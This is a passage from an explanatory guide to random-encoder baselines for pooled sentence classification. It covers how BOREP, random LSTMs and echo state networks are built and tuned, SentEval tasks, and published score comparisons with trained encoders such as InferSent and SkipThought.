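# Random-encoder baselines for pooled sentence classification: how to build them, run them and read the results

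## Sentence encoders, pooling and probes

A sentence encoder is a function that turns a sentence of any length into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that other programs can use in place of the text. Most encoders are neural networks trained for days or weeks on books or hand-labelled sentences. To evaluate an encoder, developers usually train a small classifier on its vectors and measure how often it classifies new sentences correctly. A random encoder is tested the same way, but its internal weights come from a random number generator and are never trained. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) reported surprisingly high scores for random encoders on a standard set of tests.

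### From a sentence to a score

The program first replaces each word in a sentence with its word embedding, a fixed vector that stands for that word wherever it occurs. Researchers usually download a set of embeddings already derived from a very large text collection. Two popular sets are GloVe and fastText, and the versions relevant here have 300 numbers per word. For example, one of the standard test sets includes the customer comment "We tried it out christmas night and it worked great." Its ten words become ten vectors. Both occurrences of "it" get the same vector, and no vector records its word's position in the sentence.

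In simplified notation, a sentence encoder is a function h = f(e₁, …, eₙ; θ), where the e's are the word embeddings, h is the sentence vector and θ is the encoder's own weights. Training adjusts θ, but in a random encoder θ is drawn once and then kept fixed. Because θ does not include the word embeddings, an encoder with random weights may still use embeddings trained on billions of words of text.

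A common choice for f is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network. It processes the sentence word by word, updating a vector called the hidden state from the current embedding and the previous hidden state. A bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence once in each direction and concatenates the two states at each word. The two "it"s now have different vectors because different words surround them. With 2,048 numbers in each direction, the comment becomes ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

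Pooling combines a sentence's word vectors into one vector. Mean pooling averages the values in each dimension, while max pooling keeps the largest. Suppose three words had the vectors (1, 0), (3, −2) and (2, 5). Their mean is (2, 1) and their maximum is (3, 5). Concatenated pooling joins several pooled vectors end to end, which here gives the longer vector (2, 1, 3, 5). The pooled vectors can also come from different layers of a network. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) tests a convolutional encoder that max-pools the output of each of its four layers and joins the results. Shuffling the three vectors in the example changes neither the mean nor the maximum, so any information about word order must already be in the vectors before pooling. Some encoders skip pooling and use the last hidden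 state as the sentence vector.

From here on the encoder is frozen. The researcher runs every sentence through it, stores the vectors and fits a probe (or readout), a small classifier whose only input is the stored vector. The usual probe is logistic regression, which multiplies each dimension by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the comment is positive. Fitting the probe means finding weights that make its predictions match the labels of the training sentences. An L2 penalty discourages large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength by testing several values on validation data.

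The table reports held-out accuracy, the share of sentences outside its training data that the probe labels correctly. The Christmas comment comes from a collection of about 4,000 sentences with no separate test set, so the evaluation uses ten-fold cross-validation. This splits the collection into ten parts, fits the probe on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats until each part has been the test set once. The penalty is chosen each time using only the nine training parts.

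### Two trained encoders for comparison

SkipThought learned from running text without labels. *Skip-Thought Vectors* (Kiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) used about 74 million sentences from 11,038 books by unpublished authors. An encoder turned each sentence into a vector, and two decoders used it to generate the previous sentence and the next one. For "I could see the cat on the steps", the targets were "I got back home" and "This was strange". Training raised the probability of the correct words in both targets. The encoder was a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and its last hidden state served as the sentence vector. Kiros and colleagues trained a one-directional and a bidirectional version for roughly two weeks each and joined their outputs into a vector of 4,800 numbers. The network learned embeddings for only 20,000 words, and a linear map from existing word vectors then extended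 the vocabulary to 930,911. Later comparisons mostly use a version with layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. Conneau and colleagues put the training time of the best such model at a month.

Conneau and colleagues trained InferSent on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,000 pairs of English sentences. People labelled each pair by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM with max pooling that takes fixed GloVe embeddings as input and produces a sentence vector of 4,096 numbers. During training, it encoded the two sentences of each pair as vectors u and v. A classifier with one hidden layer of 512 units then predicted the label from u, v, their element-wise product and their absolute difference. Training updated both the LSTM and the classifier, but other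 tasks use only the encoder. Training took less than a day on one graphics processor, though labelling the pairs took a great deal of human work. A stronger version added 433,000 pairs from MultiNLI, a corpus that covers ten genres of speech and writing.

Both are historical comparison systems. Networks that produce a separate, context-dependent vector for every token soon displaced them, and according to *What do you learn from context?* (2019), such vectors had already outperformed both. InferSent still appears in some recent work, such as *Semantic similarity estimation for domain specific data using BERT and other techniques* (2025), which included the version that uses fastText embeddings. The two systems matter for random encoders because the original comparisons used them.

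### SentEval and its tasks

By 2018 most groups tested their encoders on roughly the same datasets, but each group used its own preprocessing and classifier. Many of the datasets are small, so minor differences in set-up could change the outcome. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) packaged the datasets with one evaluation procedure. The user supplies a function that turns a batch of sentences into vectors, and the toolkit runs the evaluation. Its standard probe is logistic regression, trained in batches of 64 until validation performance has failed to improve five times. Kiros and colleagues had already used only linear classifiers like this one, to measure the vectors directly, and Conneau and colleagues argued that a model with few parameters suits small datasets.

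Downstream tasks are practical tests, such as telling praise from complaint. Wieting and Kiela used ten. The sizes below come from the *SentEval* documentation, and the chance levels from *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018).

| Task | Material | What the probe predicts | Classes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11,000 sentences from film reviews | positive or negative | 2 | 50.0% |
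| CR | 4,000 sentences from product reviews | positive or negative | 2 | 63.8% |
| MPQA | 11,000 short phrases, such as "don't want" | positive or negative | 2 | 68.8% |
| SUBJ | 10,000 sentences | subjective or objective | 2 | 50.0% |
| SST2 | 67,000 training and 1,800 test items from film reviews | positive or negative | 2 | 50.0% |
| TREC | 6,000 training and 500 test questions | type of question | 6 | 21.2% |
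| SICK-R | 4,500 training and 4,900 test pairs | relatedness, from 1 to 5 | a score | r = 0 |
| SICK-E | 4,500 training and 4,900 test pairs | entailment, contradiction or neutral | 3 | 56.7% |
| MRPC | 4,100 training and 1,700 test pairs from news | paraphrase or not | 2 | 66.5% |
| STSB | 5,700 training and 1,400 test pairs | similarity, from 0 to 5 | a score | r = 0 |

The chance figures are consistent with always predicting the most common class, not with uniform guessing, which would give 50% on CR because it has two classes. Always predicting the most common class is also the better baseline, because a probe can learn to do this without using the sentence vector. TREC classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. For example, "What are the twin cities?" calls for a location. In SICK-E and MRPC, the probe compares two sentences with vectors u and v. Its input concatenates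 u, v, |u − v| and u ∗ v, so it is four times as long as one sentence vector. In SICK-R and STSB, the probe predicts a probability for each possible score, and the reported result is Pearson's correlation r between the predictions and the human ratings.

A good result on sentiment does not show what information the vector holds. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues therefore added ten probing tasks, each testing one simple property of the sentence. They drew sentences of 5 to 28 words from the Toronto Book Corpus and made 100,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test examples per task, with equal numbers in every class. The original SkipThought model was trained on the same corpus, so its training data may include some of these sentences.

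| Task | What the probe predicts | Classes | Chance if classes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | length of the sentence, in bins | 6 | 16.7% |
| WC | which of 1,000 mid-frequency words occurs | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| TreeDepth | depth of the grammatical tree | 8 | 12.5% |
| TopConst | sequence of top-level phrases | 20 | 5% |
| BShift | whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 2 | 50% |
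| Tense | tense of the main verb | 2 | 50% |
| SubjNum | singular or plural subject of the main clause | 2 | 50% |
| ObjNum | singular or plural object of the main clause | 2 | 50% |
| SOMO | whether another word has replaced a noun or verb | 2 | 50% |
| CoordInv | whether two joined clauses have changed places | 2 | 50% |

TopConst sorts sentences into twenty classes by their sequence of top-level phrases, with nineteen classes for the most common sequences and one for all the others. "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" belongs to the class adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase. One BShift item is "What you are doing out there?", in which "you" and "are" have been swapped. In SOMO (semantic odd man out), one altered sentence contains "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy" instead of "spoonful". The replacement forms word pairs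 about as frequent as the original ones, so rare pairs don't reveal the change. CoordInv reverses the clauses of a compound sentence. One original sentence opens with "They might be only memories" and ends, after a "but", with "I can still feel each one". The altered version puts the second clause first.

Some altered sentences in SOMO are odd but acceptable, such as one with "large round onion" in place of "large round cork", and human judges reached only 81.2% on the task. The floor is also less certain than it looks. For SentLen, WC and TreeDepth, Conneau and colleagues report majority-vote accuracies of 20.0%, 0.5% and 17.9%, which are higher than they would be with equal-sized classes. The copy of the data in Hugging Face's *Linguistic Probing Benchmark from SentEval* also has seven tree depths, while the paper has eight. Counting the labels in the test file gives the exact floor.

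### The attribution question

Suppose a probe on a trained encoder gets the Christmas comment right, and most of the other product reviews too. It is tempting to credit the training, but the accuracy has four possible sources:

- the pretrained word vectors, since the embedding of "great" may already be enough to mark the comment as praise;
- the untrained architecture with its pooling, which mixes information from neighbouring words and selects among the results whatever the weights happen to be;
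- the classifier with its input dimension, since a probe with 4,096 inputs can fit many more labellings of the training sentences than one with 300 (its readout capacity is larger);
- the encoder's learned weights.

The question is how much each component contributed to a given accuracy. SkipThought's month of computing and InferSent's 570,000 labelled pairs affected only the learned weights.

Comparing a probe's score with chance cannot show whether training the encoder helped. The gap combines the effect of training with everything else that separates the system from a guesser, so it can be large even if training contributed nothing. On SICK-E, for example, Conneau and colleagues note that earlier work got good accuracy just by checking for explicit negation words. Any encoder that lets the probe detect a "no" or a "not" can therefore beat chance on that task, whether or not the encoder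 was trained.

Comparing two trained encoders does not help much either. InferSent and SkipThought differ in word embeddings, architecture, training objective and use of layer normalization, and Wieting and Kiela observed that nobody could say which of these differences explained the results. The two encoders' vectors also differ in length.

A comparison isolates the effect of the learned weights only if both encoders use the same embeddings, architecture, pooling, vector length and probe, and differ only in whether θ is trained or random. The gap is the trained encoder's score minus the matched random encoder's score.

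## How to build a random encoder

A matched random encoder is easy to build. Wieting and Kiela built three kinds on top of pretrained word embeddings. BOREP multiplies each word embedding by a random matrix and pools the results. RandLSTM runs the embeddings through an LSTM with random weights. The echo state network (ESN) is a simpler recurrent network in which the builder controls how quickly the influence of earlier words fades. Wieting and Kiela trace the idea of random encoders to perceptrons from 1961 whose first layer was random and fixed.

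### BOREP

BOREP is short for bag of random embedding projections. Its formula is

h = pool(We₁, …, Weₙ)

where W is a random matrix with D rows and d columns. Here d is the length of a word embedding and D is the length the builder wants for the sentence vector. Each entry of W comes from a uniform distribution between −1/√d and 1/√d. With 300-number embeddings and a sentence vector of 4,096 numbers, W has about 1.2 million entries, all between −0.058 and 0.058.

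The encoder must apply the same W to every word of every sentence, in both the training and test data. If the program drew a new matrix for each batch, probe weights learned on one batch would be useless on the next.

To show what the projection does, this example uses two-number embeddings and a W whose three rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The values are whole numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

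| Word | Embedding e | Projection We |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| not | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −2) |
| film | (0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |

Mean pooling gives (0, 2/3, −2/3). The mean of the three original embeddings is (0, 2/3), and multiplying it by W gives the same result. This holds for any W, because averaging and matrix multiplication are both linear. The third number is always the first minus the second, so the vector is longer, but a linear probe could already compute everything in it from the mean embedding.

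Max pooling gives (1, 1, 1). Pooling the original embeddings first gives (1, 1), and W times (1, 1) is (1, 1, 0), so this time the order of the two operations matters. The third row of W subtracts a word's second number from its first, and max pooling keeps the largest difference in the sentence, which comes from "good". The maximum embedding alone does not determine that difference. For example, a sentence whose two words had the embeddings (1, 1) and (0, 0) would also have the maximum (1, 1), but its third pooled value would be 0.

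Reordering the three words changes neither result. Wieting and Kiela tried adding positional encodings, vectors that depend on a word's place in the sentence, and found that these did not help.

BOREP can optionally include a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the formula it comes after pooling, so it turns the mean-pooled vector into (0, 2/3, 0). The third number is then no longer the first minus the second, and the probe gets nonlinear features even with mean pooling.

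Concatenating the outputs of k pooling functions turns a sentence vector of D dimensions into one of kD. With two functions, a BOREP encoder whose matrix W has 4,096 rows would produce 8,192 numbers per sentence, and on sentence-pair tasks the probe's input would grow from 16,384 numbers to 32,768. To compare it with a trained encoder of 4,096 dimensions, the builder has to cut W to 2,048 rows. Wieting and Kiela avoided the problem by choosing either mean or max pooling for each task.

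*Neural Language Priors* (Enguehard, Busbridge and colleagues, 2019) independently rebuilt these encoders and added several others, including a random convolutional network. This network applies a random linear function to each window of k neighbouring words and then pools the results. It is the same as BOREP when k = 1, and the two scored indistinguishably in the paper's check. Word order affects the vector when the window is wider.

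### RandLSTM

RandLSTM has the same architecture as InferSent, though Wieting and Kiela also allowed mean pooling:

h = pool(BiLSTM(e₁, …, eₙ))

At each word, an LSTM updates a memory c and a hidden state. Three gates, each a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, control the update. Every gate has the form σ(Veᵢ + Rhᵢ₋₁ + b), where σ is the sigmoid function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, and each gate has its own V, R and b. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate how much new material enters, and the output gate how much of the memory appears in the new hidden state:

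cᵢ = forget ∗ cᵢ₋₁ + input ∗ tanh(V′eᵢ + R′hᵢ₋₁ + b′)

hᵢ = output ∗ tanh(cᵢ)

Every weight and bias is drawn from the uniform distribution between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the size of the hidden state. The BOREP range has the same form but a different d. With 2,048 units in each direction, the limits are ±0.022. An encoder of this size contains about 38 million random numbers, some thirty times as many as the BOREP matrix.

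PyTorch's default initialization makes custom sampling code unnecessary. A new LSTM module starts with uniform weights and biases in exactly this range, so an untrained bidirectional LSTM followed by pooling is a RandLSTM. The default weights of a linear layer likewise match BOREP's W, but the builder must switch off the layer's bias because BOREP has none.

The published description is enough to reproduce both encoders approximately. Enguehard and colleagues ran their own BOREP and RandLSTM on eight tasks, and the largest difference from the original scores was 2.7 points, on TREC, where theirs was higher. On film reviews, their RandLSTM reached 76.9%, against 77.2% in the original. Some differences were to be expected, because they used max pooling throughout, while Wieting and Kiela chose the pooling by task.

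Other architectures can be made into random encoders the same way, by keeping the structure and drawing the weights at random. A random TreeLSTM, which combines word vectors along the branches of a sentence's grammatical tree, needs more care. Enguehard and colleagues built one that had the best TREC score of their encoders, 90.3% against 88.5% for BOREP. But its trees came from the Stanford parser, which was itself trained on annotated sentences. Such an encoder has random weights but still benefits from the parser's training, as well as from the training behind the word embeddings.

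### Echo state networks

An ESN is a recurrent network without gates. Its usual form is

h̃ᵢ = φ(Veᵢ + Rhᵢ₋₁ + b)

hᵢ = (1 − α)hᵢ₋₁ + αh̃ᵢ

where V is the random input matrix, R is the random recurrent matrix and φ is an activation function. The leaking rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the state each new word replaces.

Anyone working from the original paper should know that its formula has the pooling symbol where φ belongs. This must be a slip, since pooling combines the vectors of several words and the formula contains only one vector at that point. The standard version, which Lukoševičius (2012), in *A Practical Guide to Applying Echo State Networks*, sets out, has tanh there. Wieting and Kiela found that tanh worked poorly on their tasks, and chose between ReLU and no activation at all. They also left out the bias and the leaking, which reduces the update to

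hᵢ = φ(Veᵢ + Rhᵢ₋₁)

Without an activation function, and starting from a state of zero, it unrolls into a plain sum:

hᵢ = Veᵢ + RVeᵢ₋₁ + R²Veᵢ₋₂ + …

A word's contribution passes through R once for each later step, so it depends on how far back the word is. If the input matrix V is the toy W and R halves every number, the two states for "not good" are (−1, 1, −2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), with mean (−0.25, 0.75, −1). For "good not", they are (1, 0, 1) and (−0.5, 1, −1.5), with mean (0.25, 0.5, −0.25). BOREP would give both phrases the same mean, (0, 0.5, −0.5). Wieting and Kiela made the network bidirectional, like the LSTM, and pooled its states.

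How fast a word's influence fades depends mainly on the spectral radius of R, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Without an activation function, the influence left after many steps is roughly proportional to the spectral radius raised to the number of steps. About 11% remains after ten words with a radius of 0.8, compared with about 0.01% with a radius of 0.4. Lukoševičius recommends a larger radius for tasks that need a longer memory.

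The builder can set the radius exactly:

1. Draw the entries of R from a distribution centred on zero.
2. Set a chosen fraction of them to zero. This fraction is the sparsity.
3. Compute the largest absolute eigenvalue and divide R by it, which gives a radius of 1.
4. Multiply R by the radius wanted.

The width of the distribution in the first step does not matter, because the division removes it.

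The network is named after the echo state property, which means that after a long enough input, the network's state no longer depends on where it started. Wieting and Kiela give the common rule that a spectral radius below 1 secures this property in most cases. Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012) showed in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property* that the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. One of their counterexamples is a two-unit tanh network with recurrent weights 0, 10, −0.012 and 1.1. Its spectral radius is 0.977, but with no input it can settle into any of three states, depending on its starting point.

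For sentence vectors this matters less than it does for the endless signals that ESNs usually process. Sentences are short, and if every sentence starts from the same state, the encoder gives the same vector for the same words whether or not the property holds. The search by Wieting and Kiela even included a radius of exactly 1.0. They tuned five things on validation data:

| Setting | Values tried |
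|---|---|
| Pooling | mean, max |
| Activation | ReLU, none |
| Spectral radius of R | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |
| Largest absolute entry of V | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Sparsity of R | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 |

That makes 256 combinations, while RandLSTM had two, one for each kind of pooling. Many of the 256 are near-duplicates. With ReLU or no activation, no bias and a starting state of zero, doubling V doubles the sentence vector, so the four input scales differ only in how easily the classifier fits the result. In a tanh network the scale of V would matter much more, because large inputs push the units' outputs towards −1 or 1.

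Still, Wieting and Kiela tried far more settings for the ESN than for the other two encoders, and they name this as the likely reason for its better scores. Enguehard and colleagues ran an ESN with fixed settings: a radius of 1.0, a largest input weight of 0.1 and a sparsity of 0.5. It scored 70.4% on film reviews, compared with 78.1% for the tuned original, and it scored below the original on every other task they ran except TREC. Their use of max pooling throughout may explain some of the drop. An untuned ESN can evidently be a weak baseline for judging a trained encoder.

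### The scale of the random weights

A random encoder's weights can be drawn from different distributions. Wieting and Kiela compared six initialization schemes for BOREP and RandLSTM. The scores below are their averages over ten tasks, with correlations multiplied by 100.

| Scheme | How it draws the weights | BOREP | RandLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | uniform within ±1/√d | 81.8 | 81.8 |
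| Uniform | uniform within ±0.1 | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| Normal | normal, standard deviation 1 | 81.5 | 69.4 |
| Orthogonal | as the heuristic, then made orthogonal | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| He | width depends on the number of inputs | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| Xavier | width depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs | 82.0 | 81.8 |

BOREP's average score hardly changes across the six versions. The true spread may be even smaller than the printed one, because four of the six printed averages are lower than the average of the scores printed beside them. Recomputed from those scores, all six averages fall between 82.0 and 82.1. The mismatch probably comes from errors in the column for STSB, the sentence-similarity task, where five of the six BOREP entries are 72.1. The main results list 68.5 for the heuristic version, and using that score gives its printed average of 81.8.

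BOREP is stable to changes in the scale of W because the probe can compensate for them. If every entry of W becomes ten times larger, so does every pooled value, with mean or max pooling and with or without ReLU, and the probe can make its own weights ten times smaller. The scale affects only the L2 penalty and how the probe's training proceeds.

In an LSTM, the probe cannot compensate for the scale of the weights, because each state passes through sigmoid and tanh functions and then returns as input for the next word. Suppose the 2,048 numbers in the previous state are each about 0.5 in size. A gate multiplies each number by a random weight and adds up the results. Under the heuristic scheme, this sum is typically about 0.3, which the sigmoid turns into a gate that is 57% open. With weights of standard deviation 1, the sum is typically about 23, and about nine gates in ten are more than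 95% open or more than 95% shut.

Replacing one word can now flip some gates from open to shut. This changes the state, which flips other gates at the next word, so two sentences that differ by one word can end up with unrelated vectors. Researchers have studied this behaviour most closely in simpler recurrent networks. Lukoševičius warns that a large spectral radius can produce several resting states, cycles or chaos, and Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2023) put the start of chaos in large random networks at a radius of 1.

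A rough calculation puts the LSTM schemes on the same scale. A large square matrix of independent random entries has a spectral radius close to the standard deviation of the entries times the square root of the number of rows. For 2,048 units, the heuristic scheme gives about 0.6, the uniform scheme 2.6 and the normal scheme 45. Across these three schemes, the average score falls as the radius rises, from 81.8 to 80.8 to 69.4. The threshold of 1 does not apply exactly to LSTMs, probably because their gates damp the feedback. He initialization in its usual form gives a radius of about 1.4 and had the best RandLSTM average of all.

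The normal scheme hurt some tasks much more than others. The correlation on STSB fell from 72.4 to 33.9, while accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 85.0% on TREC and from 87.9% to 85.8% on MPQA. This fits the explanation, because a similarity task needs similar sentences to have similar vectors, and chaotic dynamics destroy that similarity. MPQA's phrases are short, so small differences have few steps in which to grow.

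A badly scaled random LSTM would make any trained LSTM look good by comparison. If Wieting and Kiela had used the normal scheme, their baseline would have averaged twelve points lower, and readers would have attributed those twelve points to training.

### A checklist for the build

1. Start from the trained encoder's own architecture and draw new weights for it, using the initialization that its developers used before training. Add a BOREP encoder as a second baseline. It costs almost nothing and shows how far one gets without any interaction between words.

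2. Give the random encoder the same output length as the trained one, since longer vectors usually score higher. For InferSent this means 4,096 rows in BOREP's W, or 2,048 recurrent units in each direction. Wieting and Kiela object in particular to the common practice of comparing a long trained vector with the 300-number mean of the word embeddings.

3. Use the same word embeddings, and treat unknown words the same way. Wieting and Kiela used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and gave each unknown word a vector of zeros. That choice affects pooling. In the toy example, the phrase "not film" has a third max-pooled value of −1, and an unknown word in the phrase would raise it to 0. Their comparison with SkipThought does not meet this condition, because SkipThought used older embeddings, and they call it "not entirely fair" for that reason.

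4. Exclude padding from the pooling. Programs fill up short sentences with empty positions so that a batch has equal lengths, and these positions can distort the scores badly.

5. Repeat the whole run with several seeds, the numbers that start the random generator. Wieting and Kiela used five seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. For RandLSTM, the standard deviation ranged from 0.1 points on MPQA to 1.1 on TREC, with its small test set, so a single draw can mislead by a point or more on some tasks.

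6. Choose the pooling and any other settings on validation data, never on the test set. To measure the gap, use the trained encoder's pooling for both encoders. Letting only the random encoder pick its pooling answers a different question, namely how high a score is possible without training. The choice often matters little: when Wieting and Kiela used one ESN setting for all tasks, the one with the best validation accuracy on the classification tasks, its film-review score was 78.2% instead of 78.1%. On STSB, however, the correlation fell from 74.4 to 70.0.

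7. Fit the same probe with the same settings on both sets of vectors. Wieting and Kiela kept SentEval's defaults: the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.001, no dropout and at most 200 passes through the training data.

### Ready-made code

The released code for the original experiments is a Python program that runs each encoder from a single command. The user first downloads SentEval and a file of word embeddings, such as GloVe. Options set the encoder type, pooling, output size, activation and, for the ESN, the spectral radius, input scale and sparsity. The example commands set the output size to 4,096 for BOREP but 2,048 for the two recurrent encoders, which are bidirectional and so produce vectors twice as long as the size entered. The licence prohibits commercial use.

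LightAutoML, an open-source library for automated machine learning, contains separate versions of BOREP and the random LSTM. Both exclude padding when they pool, but their defaults are unsuitable for a baseline. By default, LightAutoML's *BOREP* uses mean pooling and an orthogonal matrix, and its output has 300 dimensions, the same as its input. A square orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects the mean embedding. Neither changes the best fit of logistic regression with an L2 penalty, so with that classifier the encoder is equivalent to the plain bag of embeddings. The user has to raise the output size and should also try max pooling.

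The random seed can also cause a problem. LightAutoML resets it to 42 every time a program creates one of these encoders, so five encoders with the same settings will have identical weights. The standard deviation across them won't measure how much results vary with the random weights. To fix this, the user needs to either change the line that resets the seed or draw new weights after creating each encoder.

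## How random encoders score against trained ones

In 2017, Conneau and colleagues included an untrained encoder in the results table for InferSent, with the same architecture and word embeddings but its initial random weights. In the table below, it appears between the bag of GloVe embeddings and the version of InferSent trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI. This and the later tables give correlations multiplied by 100, and all averages are simple means of the task scores.

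| Encoder | MR | CR | SUBJ | MPQA | SST2 | TREC | MRPC | SICK-R | SICK-E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of GloVe embeddings | 78.7 | 78.5 | 91.6 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 83.6 | 72.1 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 81.2 |
| Untrained LSTM | 77.5 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 73.2 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Trained LSTM (InferSent) | 81.1 | 86.3 | 92.4 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 86.3 | 86.0 |

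The untrained LSTM beat the bag of embeddings on seven of the nine tasks but did worse on film reviews. Training the LSTM added another 3.1 points on average.

On one task in the same table, STS14, the gap was ten times as large. STS14 consists of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings from 0 to 5. The evaluation correlates these ratings with the cosine of the angle between the two sentence vectors, without fitting a probe. The trained LSTM reached a correlation of 0.70, the bag of embeddings 0.54 and the untrained LSTM only 0.39. A probe can weight the useful dimensions more heavily, but a cosine has no weights to adjust. The small gaps elsewhere in the table therefore apply only to vectors that a fitted classifier will process. In a search for similar sentences by cosine, the random encoder would do much worse than the trained one and worse than the bag of embeddings.

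### One architecture, seven kinds of training

A year later, Conneau and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in the paper that introduced the ten probing tasks. They took three architectures, trained each one in seven ways and also tested it untrained. All versions used the same fixed fastText embeddings. The seven kinds of training were:

- an autoencoder, which has to reproduce the sentence it has just encoded;
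- translation into French, German or Finnish, each with about two million sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings;
- parsing, in which the network writes out the grammatical tree of the sentence;
- SkipThought, here reduced to predicting the next sentence, with 30 million sentences from the Toronto Book Corpus;
- entailment, with about a million sentence pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI.

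The next table lists scores for the bidirectional LSTM with max pooling after five of these, and for the mean of the fastText embeddings. The German and Finnish versions both averaged 81.4.

| Training | MR | CR | SUBJ | MPQA | SST2 | TREC | MRPC | SICK-E | SICK-R | STSB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder | 78.2 | 80.2 | 91.8 | 88.0 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 74.4 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 70.2 | 80.9 |
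| Untrained | 75.6 | 78.2 | 90.0 | 88.1 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 79.9 |
| Parsing | 65.2 | 74.4 | 88.3 | 80.2 | 66.5 | 85.0 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 65.1 | 36.1 | 70.8 |
| Autoencoder | 68.3 | 74.0 | 87.2 | 84.6 | 70.8 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 75.3 | 70.4 | 55.1 | 74.2 |
| French | 76.5 | 81.1 | 91.4 | 89.7 | 77.7 | 89.6 | 75.1 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 68.8 | 80.8 |
| SkipThought | 78.0 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 73.2 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 71.5 | 81.6 |
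| Entailment | 79.2 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 83.5 | 86.0 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 76.6 | 83.8 |

These rows come close to the ideal comparison, because only the training changes. The gap depends heavily on the training task. Compared with the untrained LSTM, entailment training raised the average by 3.9 points, SkipThought training by 1.7, and translation training by 0.9 to 1.5. Autoencoder training lowered the average by 5.7 points and parsing by 9.1. On film reviews, the autoencoder scored 68.3%, over seven points below the same network with random weights.

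The probing results suggest why. An autoencoder has to encode everything about its sentence, and the trained network scored 99.1% on sentence length. But it scored 17.5% on word content, where the probe must identify which of 1,000 words the sentence contains, compared with 88.8% before training. The decoder could evidently still recover many of the words, since it had learned to reproduce the sentence. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the network stores the words in a complex form that a simple probe can't read easily. A sentiment probe would have the same trouble if it had to detect "great" or "awful" in the vector.

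TREC, which tests question-type classification, is an exception. Every trained version of the max-pooled LSTM, even the parser and the autoencoder, beat the untrained one on it by at least 4.4 points.

Entailment training raised or maintained every downstream score, yet it lowered all ten probing scores. For example, accuracy on the number of the subject fell from 85.8% to 80.7%, and accuracy on swapped neighbouring words fell from 70.6% to 65.1%. The ten probing tasks did not measure whatever entailment training added that helped with product reviews. Training on translation had nearly the opposite effect. With French, accuracy rose to 90.3% on subject number and from 71.8% to 81.9% on top-level phrases, but it dropped from 88.8% to 58.3% on word content.

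Conneau and colleagues concluded from the untrained LSTM's good scores that the architecture must contain "priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". The probing results support this better than the downstream results do. The untrained LSTM scored higher than the mean of the embeddings on nine of the ten probing tasks, all except word content. On the downstream tasks, however, the mean of the embeddings scored higher on six, lower on three and the same on one. On film reviews, for example, it scored 2.6 points higher than the untrained LSTM and one point lower than the LSTM with the best training.

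### Pooling and architecture without training

The study by Conneau and colleagues can be used to test whether max pooling alone accounts for the untrained scores. It includes an untrained LSTM that uses its last hidden state as the sentence vector and an untrained convolutional network that also ends in max pooling. The third column of scores is the average over the ten downstream tasks, and the last five columns give scores on probing tasks.

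| Untrained encoder | MR | STSB | Average | SentLen | WC | TopConst | BShift | CoordInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean of embeddings) | 78.2 | 70.2 | 80.9 | 66.6 | 91.6 | 68.1 | 50.8 | 54.8 |
| LSTM, last state | 69.7 | 54.8 | 73.2 | 36.7 | 43.8 | 76.3 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| LSTM, max pooling | 75.6 | 70.2 | 79.9 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| Gated ConvNet, max pooling | 65.5 | 38.9 | 65.1 | 90.3 | 17.1 | 47.5 | 62.0 | 59.6 |

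Replacing the LSTM's last state with max pooling raised the downstream average by 6.7 points and doubled accuracy on word content. The last state did better on only one probing task in the table, TopConst, by 4.5 points.

The convolutional network also used max pooling, but it did worse than the LSTM without pooling. It scored 65.5% on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and only 17.1% on word content. So max pooling can preserve a lot of information about the words, but only if the vectors it receives still contain that information.

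The gated ConvNet adds positional encodings to the word embeddings and passes them through eight convolutional layers, each with 512 units and a window of three words. Each layer filters its output through gates like those of an LSTM. After eight layers, every output depends on a span of up to 17 words, which each layer has mixed again with random weights. This probably makes the individual words hard to recover. The positional encodings may explain why the network was the best of the untrained encoders at predicting sentence length, since longer sentences contain positions that shorter ones do not.

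Convolution itself probably does not cause poor scores. Enguehard and colleagues built a single-layer random convolutional network that scored 74.9% on film reviews with a window of three words. Every encoder in their study used max pooling, 4,096-dimensional vectors and pretrained embeddings, so any difference in the scores comes from the random architecture or the scale of its weights.

| Random encoder, max-pooled | MR | TREC | SICK-E | Average of eight tasks |
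|---|---|---|---|---|
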